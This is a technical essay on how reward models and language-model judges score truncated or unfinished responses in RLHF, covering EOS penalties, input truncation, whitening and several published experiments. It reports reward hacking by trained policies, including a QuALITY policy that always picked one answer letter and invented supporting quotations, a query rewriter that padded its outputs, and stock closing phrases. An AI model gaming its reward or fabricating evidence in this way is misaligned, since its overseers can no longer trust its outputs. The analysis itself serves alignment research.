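Some points within a response are worse places to score it than others. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs scores for partial text because it steers a language model while it writes, without training it. The model writes a short segment, a standard reward model scores the text so far, and the software either keeps the segment or discards it and samples another.

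They end a segment where the language model becomes unsure about the next token. The measure is the entropy of its predictions over the vocabulary $V$:

$$\mathcal{H}(t) = -\sum_{v \in V} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The software ends the segment just before token $t$ if the entropy reaches a threshold, which was 3.0 for the Llama model. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 3.0 equals the uncertainty of an even choice among about 20 tokens. The idea is that entropy is usually low in the middle of a phrase and higher at the start of a new thought, so splitting at these points tends to separate complete units of meaning.

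On the Helpful-Harmless data, cutting text at these points brought the reward model's accuracy closer to its accuracy on full responses than the other segmentation methods Li and colleagues tested. The scores of the partial texts also correlated more strongly with those of the complete responses. Li and colleagues conclude that a standard reward model can approximate a value function at such points, though not at arbitrary tokens.

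This is hard to reconcile with Nikulkov's results unless the place of the cut matters a lot. On the same dataset, a standard reward model got only 53.3% at the midpoint, against 72.2% at the last token. The midpoint usually falls inside a sentence, whereas a text cut after a complete thought looks more like the finished texts the reward model has learned to score. The summary in the table of tokens fits this explanation, with an output of −1.83 at "alone" but 0.24 at the question mark, close to the 0.65 at the EOS token. However, the two papers used different reward models and tests, so the place of the cut may not fully explain the difference.

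Scores at these better positions are still not on the same scale as scores for full responses. Li and colleagues found that longer partial texts get higher scores on average, so they raise the score a segment must reach linearly as the response grows. If the threshold starts at 6 and the target for a 128-token response is 8, a 64-token partial text must reach 7. A pipeline that put truncated and finished responses into the same GRPO group without such an adjustment would be comparing scores on different scales.

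The method works well enough to suggest that partial scores carry information. With the Llama model, it took 75.8 minutes per 100 responses, against 234.7 minutes for writing 20 full responses and keeping the best. Its average reward was 8.30, compared with 7.85 for a method that uses the reward model at every token. That comparison somewhat favours Li and colleagues' method, because the same reward model was used to select the segments and grade the results. GPT-4 also rated their method higher, at 6.28 out of 10 against 5.82.

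A length cap ignores such boundaries and stops the policy after a fixed number of tokens. A pipeline could go back to the last boundary before the cap and read the score there, but in some tasks, such as mathematics, the decisive part of the response may not have been written yet. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models for mathematics, including process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They removed parts of the input and measured how much the score changed. Removing the last half of the solution often changed the score more than removing the entire question.

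A score that changes when a solution is truncated is not necessarily wrong, since half a solution is weaker evidence than a whole one. But truncation also made a small process reward model worse at choosing between solutions. When the model chose among four complete solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.2%, compared with 64.4% for the policy on its own. When it saw only the first half of each solution, accuracy was 65.0%, so roughly a third of the improvement remained. The differences are small, so that fraction is only a rough estimate. Still, the result is consistent with the fact that a solution can be correct halfway through and wrong at the end.

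### An EOS token added to cut text

If the pipeline adds an EOS token to a truncated response, the reward model's score comes from a position it was trained to score, but the token changes what the score measures. A model such as TCRM treats "Rome, also known as" without an EOS token as the beginning of a response and estimates how good the full response will be. Once the token is added, the same text is a complete response that ends mid-phrase, and a good reward model should penalize it for that.

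Whether an actual reward model does so depends on its training pairs. If some of the rejected responses broke off like this and the preferred ones did not, the model could learn to penalise it. If every response in the data was finished, the model was never trained on an EOS token after "also known as", and it has to extrapolate a score from similar texts. A cut right after a full stop, as in the Canberra answer with a cap of 8 tokens, leaves no sign of truncation for the model to detect.

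Qi and colleagues followed an existing training recipe and do not say whether their shortened responses ended with an EOS token. If they cut the text before the software added EOS tokens, the models learned from pairs in which both responses stopped abruptly and were then followed by a normal EOS token. That training would not teach a model to penalize the truncated text about Rome. If they cut the text afterwards, the shortened responses had no EOS token, and the models learned to give scores at ordinary tokens in the middle of sentences. Either procedure is compatible with the good benchmark results, but the resulting models would treat truncated responses differently in reinforcement learning.

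### Language models as judges of cut text

A language model used as a judge receives the response and a prompt describing what to grade, then writes its score as text, so there is no score position to get wrong. How it scores a truncated response depends on whether it detects the truncation and whether the instructions make the truncation relevant.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to coach dental hygiene students and had five larger models judge the coaching on seven criteria. The coaches' length cap was 1,536 tokens, three times the median length of the training responses. One coach, based on Qwen3-8B, reached the cap in 35 of the 400 responses it wrote under two of its training conditions. The table compares the judges' average scores, from 0 to 1, for those 35 responses and the other 365.

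| Judge | Completeness, truncated / complete | Instruction following, truncated / complete | Relevance, truncated / complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.800 / 0.854 | 0.636 / 0.816 | 0.607 / 0.990 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.914 / 0.947 | 0.693 / 0.864 | 0.979 / 0.992 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.892 / 0.939 | 0.629 / 0.992 | 0.629 / 0.998 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.829 / 0.846 | 0.271 / 0.955 | 0.436 / 0.981 |
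| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.807 / 0.781 | 0.714 / 0.991 | 0.479 / 0.988 |

All five judges gave the truncated responses lower scores for following instructions, and four of them gave much lower scores for relevance. Completeness scores hardly changed, and GPT-6.1 Sol rated the truncated responses slightly more complete. DeShong and colleagues call this a failure because truncation should lower the completeness score.

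That verdict seems too harsh. The paper also reports that nearly all of the truncated responses gave the feedback first, followed by repeated, unrelated or invented text until the cap. The useful part may well have been complete, even though the coach had not stopped. Under the completeness prompt, the judge assesses whether the response covers the important clinical points, not whether it ends properly. A judge that follows this prompt closely could reasonably give such a response a high score, and the low relevance scores show that GPT-6.1 Sol did not simply overlook the extra text.

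The difference is also tiny. DeShong and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this comparison, and the judges scored in steps of 0.25. If four of the 35 truncated responses had each scored one step lower, GPT-6.1 Sol's average for them would have been below its average for complete responses. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of truncation from whatever made those prompts difficult for this coach. It gives little indication of how judges treat the more common case, in which the cap removes the end of a good answer.

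A judge's instructions can specify how to score truncated responses. Li and colleagues limited responses to 128 new tokens and told GPT-4 and Claude-3 not to lower the score of a response that appeared cut off because of length. This is sensible when comparing methods that all work under the same short cap. In reinforcement learning, the same instruction would remove much of the pressure on the policy to finish within the limit.

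## Text the reward model never sees and text added after the answer

Software often truncates a long text to fit the reward model's input limit before scoring it, so the policy's reward depends on only part of what it wrote. If the policy keeps writing after it finishes its answer, the score also covers the extra text, which can raise or lower the score.

### What a cut removes

Input limits are common. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, cut inputs at 2,048 tokens when they trained their reward models. A 1,500-token prompt and a 900-token response would together exceed this limit by 352 tokens, which the software would have to remove from one end.

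If truncation removes the end of the text, the reward model receives the whole prompt and the first 548 tokens of the response. It doesn't receive the EOS token or the conclusion, which in mathematics usually contains the answer. The score then comes from an ordinary token in the middle of the response, where standard training doesn't make the model's output reliably meaningful.

If the software cuts the start, the response keeps its EOS token, but the prompt loses its first 352 tokens. Those tokens often contain instructions for the whole conversation, such as which language to use. A response that ignores the missing instruction can then get a high score, and because the score position is normal, nothing looks wrong. Longer responses also push out more of the prompt, so within one GRPO group, the reward model would score responses of different lengths against different parts of the same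 prompt.

If responses are truncated during reward model training and two of them differ only after the cut, the model receives identical inputs. The score difference is 0, and the model learns nothing from the pair. More often, the responses differ from the beginning, but the labeller chose between them because of something near the end that was cut. Training then pushes the model to predict that choice from the text that remains. Qi and colleagues' half-length experiments suggest that this can work well on average, but it can't work when the decisive difference comes after the cut.

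For the policy, text after an end cut costs nothing. In basic policy-gradient training, this follows from a short calculation. If the reward model reads only the first $L$ tokens, the reward is $r(x, y_{\le L})$. The average push that this reward gives to a later token, $t > L$, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y_{\le L})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})\,\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x,y_{\le L})\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t}) \,\big|\, x, y_{<t}\big]}_{=\,0}\,\Big] = 0$$

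The inner average is zero because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1, so their changes cancel. The tail after token $L$ therefore gets no push on average, whether it is nonsense or good advice. A single GRPO update does change the tail's probability, since every token shares the response's advantage, but the direction of the change depends on the visible part, and the changes average out over many samples.

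An end cut therefore prevents the reward model from restraining long responses, but does not itself reward them. The KL penalty can still keep the text past the cut close to what the original model would produce. But the same weights generate the text on both sides of the cut, so if training makes the visible part wordier, the policy will probably stay wordy past the cut.

### A query rewriter that ran into its cap

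This combination occurred in a search engine for short videos. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter language model that rewrites search queries. When a user searches after watching a video, the model uses the query and the video to write a new query that better fits what the user probably wants.

Nobody can say what the correct rewrite is, so the reward relies on the relevance model that already ranks videos in the search engine. This model scores how well the rewrite matches three sets of videos. $S_{\text{pos}}$ is its average score for videos that users tended to click, $S_{\text{neg}}$ for videos that users saw and ignored, and $S_{\text{rand}}$ for five random videos. With the production settings filled in, the original reward was

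$$r_{\text{base}} = \text{clip}\left[\frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{\,1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}}\cdot\left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}\right]$$

where clip keeps the result between 0.05 and 20. For each query the policy writes 30 rewrites. Training usually pairs the two best with the two worst and uses a loss that includes a DPO term.

The rewrite is cut to 30 tokens before the relevance model scores it, to match what the live search engine uses. The policy's length cap is also 30 tokens, so the relevance model probably receives every token the policy writes. But its input doesn't show whether the rewrite was finished, so a complete query and the first 30 tokens of a rambling one could get the same score.

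During a pilot, the policy learned to lengthen its rewrites by adding clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores when words overlap, and the clicked videos tended to cover more of these meanings than the ignored ones, so the additions raised $S_{\text{pos}}$ and left $S_{\text{neg}}$ almost unchanged. If $S_{\text{pos}}$ rises from 0.37 to 0.39 and the other averages stay the same, the reward increases by about 6%. When such a rewrite reached the cap, the truncated version still scored well, so training did not push the policy to stop earlier.

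The reward measures kept improving throughout, but the average length and the truncation rate revealed the problem. Length rose gradually from week to week, while the truncation rate rose sharply. Both measures come from the policy's recorded outputs and do not depend on the relevance model's scores.

Wen and colleagues fixed the problem by adding two factors to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{base}} \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{25}{\text{length}},\,1\right)^{0.05} \cdot 0.98^{\,\text{cut}}$$

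Here "cut" is 1 if the cap stopped the rewrite and 0 if the policy produced an EOS token. The first factor discourages the extra clauses, and the second supplies the information the relevance model lacked. To test the fix, they trained two candidates on the same week of data and evaluated both on the following week's data.

| Measure | Without the new factors | With the new factors |
|---|---|---|
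| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| $S_{\text{pos}}$ | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| $S_{\text{pos}}/S_{\text{rand}}$ | 11.38 | 11.83 |
| Average length (tokens) | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Truncation rate | 82% | 38% |

The effect is large considering that a rewrite that hits the cap loses only about 3% of its reward, less than the 6% gain in the example above. Pair selection may explain this. If many of the 30 rewrites have nearly equal scores, a 3% deduction can change which two score highest, and training then raises the probability of those two.

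If truncated rewrites count as 30 tokens each, the finished ones averaged about 16 tokens without the new factors and 19 with them. Since the finished rewrites did not get shorter, the whole reduction in average length came from fewer rewrites hitting the cap, though more than a third still hit it with the new factors.

The improvement in the reward is less certain than the change in length. The full reward includes the penalty, so the second candidate scores higher by incurring it less often. By a rough calculation, this accounts for most of the difference. $S_{\text{pos}}$, which excludes the penalty, rose by 5%. This is puzzling because the extra clauses were supposed to have raised this score. Perhaps they helped only up to a point, or perhaps two single training runs differ this much by chance.

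Wen and colleagues now release a new weekly version only if its reward measures improve and four other measures, including length and truncation rate, stay within set limits. Over five months, they held back four of 20 candidates under this rule, three of them for violating those limits.

### Stories cut to 482 tokens

Input truncation is also central to a dispute over *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a widely cited ICLR 2025 paper. The paper argues that ordinary RLHF can unintentionally make a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. One of its tasks uses QuALITY, a set of reading questions about long stories, and has the policy choose between two answers, A and B, and argue for its choice. During training, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

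Critics who had planned to build on the paper reproduced this pattern with its code but noticed that about 98% of the trained policy's answers were the same letter. Some runs settled on A and others on B. Before reinforcement learning, the model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

The critics traced the behaviour to the inputs. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the model, Llama 2, can process 4,096. They said this left the policy without enough information for the vast majority of questions. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, not the story, so it could judge whether the argument sounded convincing but not whether it was true. A policy could therefore always pick the same letter and invent supporting quotations without losing any reward.

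The critics then ran a corrected version in which they switched to a model with a longer context, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together. They report that accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, though their training curves show 36% to 70%. The dip early in training was partly due to the length cap, because the answer now came after the argument and some responses reached the cap before giving an answer.

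This run changed three things at once, so the researchers also ran an ablation to isolate the effect of one part of the set-up. They kept the new model and the reasoning but shortened the policy's stories and again withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy was considerably lower, but the reward hacking, in which accuracy fell while the reward rose, did not return.

The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but does not reproduce the original result by itself. The older model or the lack of reasoning must also have contributed, but the critics did not test those two separately. Their summary attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, which their ablation does not support. The original fall in accuracy was also small, from about 52% to about 50% on a task where guessing gives 50%, so a couple of percentage points can determine whether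 a new run counts as reward hacking.

The researchers who designed the set-up defend it as realistic because popular training software also truncates inputs, and many companies cannot afford to train on long contexts as the largest developers do. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article, as in earlier research on weak supervision. The critics reply that the paper does not mention these choices, and that judges in the earlier research had other aids for checking an argument.

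The argument about weak supervision is reasonable for the reward model but not for the policy. A writer who knows the source may well exploit a busy reader's ignorance of it, but in this experiment the policy usually hadn't received the relevant passage either. Its false arguments may just be confident guesses and need not conceal anything it had read. The claim about training software explains why the text was cut, but the result still isn't evidence about pipelines that supply the full text.

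The critics did not repeat the paper's experiments with human evaluators, and they report only small checks on its other task, programming. They measured the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning at 35%, similar to the original figure, and found that about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit and lost their endings. They say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found accounted for most of the effect in programming.

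### Extra words after a complete answer

When the reward model receives the full text, anything after the answer also affects the score. The score is read at the EOS token, so adding a closing sentence moves the scoring position to the end of that sentence. What the model has computed about the answer must then carry over to this later position, where the closing sentence is the most recent text.

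A true and harmless addition can lower the score. In Nikulkov's example about Rome, adding "also known as The Eternal City" lowered it, and so did false additions such as "The City of Love". In another example, the user asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the score dropped when the response continued with an eleventh. That penalty is deserved because the response went beyond the request, but the one for "The Eternal City" is a matter of taste, since some people would welcome the extra fact.

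These are single examples scored by reward models trained with Nikulkov's added terms for intermediate tokens, and other reward models may well respond differently. But they show that extra text does not always raise the score, even when it is correct.

Trained policies nevertheless learn to add text after the answer. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained Llama and Qwen models with reward models, then asked GPT-4o to look for signs of reward hacking in batches of responses. In the Llama models, it found stock closings such as "Would you like additional information?" and responses that opened with "Certainly". The researchers call this reward hacking mild because garbled or repeated tokens were rare. The smallest Qwen model had a stronger habit, beginning nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately".

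The paper prints three responses to one prompt, from three training runs of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of them, one truthful and one deceptive, end by offering more help. This is what one would expect if the closing were a matter of style, separate from the content, but three responses are far too few to establish that.

It is also unclear whether the reward model caused the habit. The policies started from chat models, which may have written such closings already, and they trained on example responses before reinforcement learning. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept the policy close to its starting point, with a target KL divergence of 0.15. Finding out whether the reward model favours an offer of help would require scoring the same response with and without it.

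Even a positive result would not prove that the reward model is wrong. People may like being offered a next step, and the reward model should learn to prefer useful offers. It is a problem if an offer earns the same bonus after a bad answer or when there is nothing left to offer.

When a text exceeds the reward model's input limit, the harm a closing does could depend on which end of the text the software cuts. If it cuts the end, a closing past the limit has no effect on the score. If it cuts the start, a 120-token closing removes another 120 tokens of the prompt from the input.

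### Controlled tests of added text

Guessing from high-scoring responses which behaviours a reward model rewards is unreliable. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests such guesses by editing responses. Given two responses, a language model proposes a behaviour that might explain why one scored higher. The method then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score goes up and the higher one goes down.

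GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter would pass. Explainers that He and colleagues trained on the results of such edits passed 38% to 48% of the time. A stock closing in a policy's output is therefore weak evidence that the reward model rewards stock closings.

Wu and colleagues ran a broader set of tests on ten leading reward models from late 2024. They took response pairs from RewardBench, changed both responses in ways that should not affect which is better, and checked whether the reward models still preferred the right one. Three of the changes added text at the end. One added a random web address, and another added a string of empty phrases, such as "and true is true", repeated five times. They made both additions to the prompt as well as to the responses.

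The third change applied to pairs of Python programs. Each program ends in a return statement, so any code after it never runs. Wu and colleagues added the worse program to the end of the better one, and vice versa, which does not change how either behaves. The table gives accuracy before and after each addition. The last three models are language models that act as judges and compare both responses at once, while the others score each response.

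| Reward model | Web address | Empty phrases | Unused code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 91% / 90% | 91% / 87% | 96% / 47% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% / 90% | 90% / 87% | 96% / 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92% / 89% | 92% / 85% | 93% / 15% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 88% / 91% | 88% / 82% | 86% / 13% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 71% / 76% | 71% / 83% | 70% / 21% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 89% / 88% | 89% / 87% | 96% / 39% |
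| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 85% / 83% | 85% / 79% | 80% / 49% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B (judge) | 90% / 90% | 90% / 89% | 97% / 62% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B (judge) | 93% / 93% | 93% / 92% | 99% / 49% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-70B (judge) | 89% / 90% | 89% / 89% | 98% / 81% |

Adding the web address made little difference, while adding the empty phrases usually lowered accuracy by a few points. The phrases raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but this is no more reassuring than a fall, because they didn't change the quality of the responses.

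The unused code had a far greater effect. Both responses then contained the same two programs in opposite order, so a model that ignored the order would be right about half the time. Three of the scoring models were right in only 13% to 21% of cases. They usually preferred the response that runs the worse program and has the better one unused at the end.

That pattern would make sense if a score read at the end of the text depended heavily on whatever came last. None of the seven scoring models stayed above 50%, while two of the three judges, which have no score position, did. But the judges also see both responses together, and two of them are much larger than any of the scoring models. Alternatively, the reward models may have learned to value corrections, and a person skimming the response might take the second program for a correction of the first.

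Wu and colleagues changed both responses in each pair, so their accuracy figures do not show whether an addition raises or lowers the score. When they looked at the scores separately, they found that some changes shifted them substantially even when the ranking stayed the same. In reinforcement learning, one response in a group may have a closing while another does not, so a shift that would cancel out if both had it becomes a difference in advantage.

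Testing the effect of repeated summaries requires removing text instead of adding it. *DynaCF* (2026) describes edits to preferred responses in reward model training that remove repetition, summaries and non-essential phrases but keep the main answer. The purpose is to measure how much the reward model relies on the removed text as a shortcut. The software discards an edited version if it overlaps too little with the original or, in some subject areas, if it fails to preserve the numbers. If no valid version remains, the method treats the response as free of such shortcuts and gives it full weight in training. Depending on how the software computes the overlap, a response that is mostly padding could therefore get full weight, because removing the padding would leave too little of the original.

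Training can also make a reward model less sensitive to wording in general. Wu and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase:

$$\big(r_\phi(x,y) - s\big)^2 + 10\,\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating and $\tilde{y}$ is the paraphrase. The training included no examples of appended text, but the model also became more robust to other changes. The average loss of accuracy across all changes shrank from 20.7 to 15.8 points on reasoning tasks, which include the programs, and from 15.3 to 7.9 points on ordinary chat. But accuracy on unchanged chat responses fell from 93.6% to 90.5%.

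## Fixed penalties for responses without an EOS token

A pipeline's record of the policy's output shows whether a response is finished, and the simplest way to use that record is to penalize responses without an EOS token. Some pipelines replace the reward model's score for an unfinished response with a fixed low number. Others keep the score and subtract a fixed amount. Developers call both rules the "EOS trick", but they fail under different conditions.

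### From a full stop to the EOS token

The fixed penalty was first used for responses without a full stop. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe the experiments behind OpenAI's 2019 code, in which a version of GPT-2 continued book passages with 24 more tokens. They wanted labellers to compare whole sentences, so they gave them only continuations with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, cut at that full stop. During reinforcement learning, a continuation without such a full stop got a fixed score of −1. Summaries, which were capped at 75 tokens, got −1 if they had no line break between tokens 55 and 75.

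"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" calls the full stop a "crude approximation" of the end of a sentence, chosen because it was easy to build into training. A sentence that ends in a question mark does not satisfy a rule that requires a full stop, while the full stop after "Mr." might.

In their 2023 post, Huang and colleagues describe code that cuts the continuation at the full stop, runs the reward model on the result, and then overwrites the score with −1 if the full stop is missing. Overwriting makes sense because the labellers had compared only continuations with a full stop, so the reward model had no training on the others. The policy learned from this rule where to end a sentence, but it could not learn when to stop generating, because the code always sampled all 24 tokens.

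OpenAI's later project on Reddit summaries had a real EOS token. Huang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's published policy always ended its summaries with an EOS token and within 48 tokens. They "suspect" this was because the code gave −1 to any summary without an EOS token, as in 2019. They cite specific lines of OpenAI's code for sampling the summary and cutting it at the EOS token, but none for the −1. They adopted the rule in their own reproduction to give every response a defined score and to encourage the policy to finish within the cap.

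Other developers use the same name for different rules. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives truncated responses a large negative score, such as −10. In TRL, the `missing_eos_penalty` option subtracts a fixed amount from the reward model's score when a response has no EOS token. Hugging Face sets it to 1 in its examples.

The table applies these versions to five summaries of the Reddit post about a troubled relationship, all scored by Huang and colleagues' largest reward model.

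| Summary | EOS token | Raw score | Replace with −1 | Replace with −10 | Subtract 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy after PPO | yes | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| Policy after DPO | no | 1.35 | −1 | −10 | 0.35 |
| Human-written | yes | −1.66 | −1.66 | −1.66 | −1.66 |
| Policy before reinforcement learning | yes | −3.42 | −3.42 | −3.42 | −3.42 |
| Base model | no | −6.72 | −1 | −10 | −7.72 |

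Only replacing the scores of unfinished summaries with −10 ranks both of them below all the finished ones. Replacing them with −1 raises the score of the base model's repetitive text by almost six points and ranks it above the human-written summary. Subtracting a penalty from the original scores leaves the DPO summary in second place.

### When replacement deters truncation

Suppose that in a GRPO group a share $p$ of the responses are truncated and get the constant $c$, while the finished ones score $m$ on average. The group's mean is then $pc + (1-p)m$, and a truncated response differs from it by

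$$c - \big[pc + (1-p)m\big] = (1-p)(c - m)$$

Training discourages truncation only if the truncated response's advantage is negative, which requires the fixed score $c$ to be less than the group's mean score $m$. This means $c$ must be lower than the score the policy can expect for finishing a response to the same prompt, whether or not $c$ is negative. The condition is much the same in PPO, where the value function's prediction replaces the group's mean.

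Suppose three finished summaries score −3.4, −3.0 and −2.6, and a truncated one gets a fixed score of −1. The advantages are −0.99, −0.55, −0.11 and 1.65, so the update makes all three finished summaries less likely and the truncated one more likely. If the fixed score is −10 instead, the advantages are 0.44, 0.57, 0.71 and −1.72.

This corrects the direction, but it also shrinks the difference in advantage between the best and worst finished summaries by about 70%, so the policy learns less about quality from that group. An even lower constant would hardly add to the deterrent, because a single outlier in a group of four cannot have an advantage below $-\sqrt{3}$, or about −1.73, and it would further shrink the differences among the finished summaries.

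In two of the examples that Huang and colleagues published with this reward model, the policy's finished summaries scored −3.42 and −3.99 before PPO, and its summaries of the same posts scored 2.87 and 1.33 afterward. A fixed score of −1 may therefore reward truncation early in training and deter it later, though two posts are too few to show how often this happens. It probably did little damage in their runs, because the policy had already learned from example responses to end its summaries, and the rule can only reward truncated responses that the policy produces.

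A fixed penalty is easier to choose when the reward has a known minimum. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of reasoning models, gives 1 for a correct answer in a marked box, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for no boxed answer, as is usual when the cap cuts off a solution. Even a wrong guess then scores better than no answer. A learned reward model has no such minimum, so no constant penalty is safe for every prompt.

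Some pipelines may unintentionally replace the scores of unfinished responses with a fixed value. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), the formula for the per-token reward multiplies the score by 1 at an EOS token and by 0 everywhere else. Read literally, the formula gives an unfinished response a reward of 0, apart from the KL penalty. This discourages unfinished responses if finished ones usually score above 0, but encourages them if finished ones usually score below 0.

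Because of the factor $(1-p)$, the deterrent also disappears when every response in the group is truncated. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports such a case on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. With a cap of 256 tokens, every response was cut off and failed the check, so all the advantages were zero and the policy learned nothing. Changing the size of the penalty could not have fixed this, because the policy had no finished response to learn from. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, about 3% of responses were truncated, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

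### When subtraction deters truncation

Let $u$ be the reward model's output at the last token of a truncated response and $d$ the deduction, so that the response gets $u - d$. Write $u = m + e$, where $m$ is the average score of finished responses to the prompt and $e$ is the difference. On average, training discourages truncation if

$$d > \mathbb{E}[e]$$

The main advantage over replacement is that the zero point of the scores no longer matters, because shifting all the scores moves both sides of the comparison equally. The disadvantage is that $u$ comes from a token whose output standard training never used, so $e$ can be large.

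If $e$ averaged zero with a standard deviation of 2, a truncated response would still outscore a finished response of average score 31% of the time after a deduction of 1. With a standard deviation of 4, this would rise to 40%. Both standard deviations are assumed, but the earlier table of outputs along one summary does show differences of several points.

Over many samples, random errors in the reward model's scores average out, leaving the effect of the deduction, but systematic errors persist. If the reward model overrates texts that reach the cap at the end of a sentence, as it may have done with the DPO summary, training will favour such texts as long as the overrating exceeds the deduction.

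Huang and colleagues observed that their reward models' outputs before the EOS token are almost always negative. This suggests that subtracting a fixed penalty would often work with these models, but mostly because truncated responses already score low. If the summary in the token table were cut at "leave", it would get −5.63 instead of 0.65, and only one point of that difference would come from the penalty. The same penalty could fail with a reward model that gives high outputs at ordinary tokens.

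Subtraction also behaves differently from replacement when a whole GRPO group is truncated. Every response loses the same amount, so the penalty cancels out and the advantages depend only on the reward model's unreliable scores. Dividing by the standard deviation of those scores then scales up even small differences to the size of ordinary advantages. Replacing every score with the same penalty would at least produce no update.

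The published evidence for TRL's rule comes from a 1-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained on the Reddit summaries with a deduction of 1. GPT-4o mini preferred its summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the model before PPO. This measures the benefit of the whole PPO run. The rule's own effect can't be separated out because there is no matching run without the deduction.

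### How normalisation and whitening change the penalty

The effect of a −1 penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model so that the starting policy's samples had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which put the penalty one standard deviation below that policy's average. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about 16% of the starting policy's samples would have scored below −1, and these would have scored higher under the rule if they had omitted the full stop. In experiments with fresh labels, they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning. Normalising it on the starting policy's samples kept the −1 penalty on a stable scale.

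Huang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, but did not rescale them. For their largest reward model, the same −1 penalty is only about half a standard deviation below zero. The penalty is also measured from the average for human writing, which scored higher than the policy's summaries from before reinforcement learning in both examples above.

Suppose a reward model gives finished responses an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Replacing a truncated response's score with −1 puts it three standard deviations below that average, while deducting 1 lowers it by one standard deviation. If another reward model gives the same responses an average of 12 with the same standard deviation, the replacement score is 13 standard deviations below average, but the deduction still lowers the score by one. If the average is 2 but the standard deviation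 is 5, the replacement score is 0.6 standard deviations below average and the deduction lowers the score by 0.2 standard deviations. A developer who changes the reward model therefore has to set the penalty again.

Whitening rescales the rewards during training. In the optional version that Huang and colleagues took from OpenAI's 2019 code, the software computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards in a small batch and changes each reward to

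$$R'_t = \frac{R_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu$$

These are per-token rewards, most of them small KL costs. The sum over a response of $n$ tokens becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} R'_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t + n\mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term scales everything, including a missing-EOS penalty, by the same factor. Much of that effect disappears because the code later whitens the advantages too. The second term depends on length. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.8$, every token adds −0.025, so 20 extra tokens subtract 0.5. A finished score of 4 becomes 5 and a penalty of −1 becomes −1.25, before adding the length term. Running to the cap then lowers the total by more than the penalty alone. With $\sigma$ above 1 and the same positive mean, each token raises the total instead. This assumes that the software leaves padding out of the sum. Otherwise every row has the same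 length and the term does not favour short responses.

Huang and colleagues trained policies with and without reward whitening. Those trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two groups did about equally well, so the lower preference rate probably reflects length. The per-token penalty could explain the shorter summaries, but only if $\sigma$ was below 1 in those runs. The experiment also doesn't show how much the missing-EOS penalty contributes, because it varied the whitening, not that penalty.

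### Completeness as a condition for scoring

Some recent pipelines check for completeness before they compute any other part of the reward. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, train language models that use tools, such as file managers and web search, to handle risky requests safely. A list of criteria written for each task, called a rubric, gives a finished trajectory (the full record of reasoning, tool calls and answers) a score from −1 to 1. The complete reward is

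$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{rubric}} - 0.6 \cdot \text{empty} & \text{if the trajectory reaches its stop condition} \\ -0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where "empty" is 1 if the final response contains no reasoning and 0 if it does. Loye and colleagues added this deduction to prevent the policy from leaving out its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. They give incomplete trajectories a constant because the rubric cannot assess them reliably.

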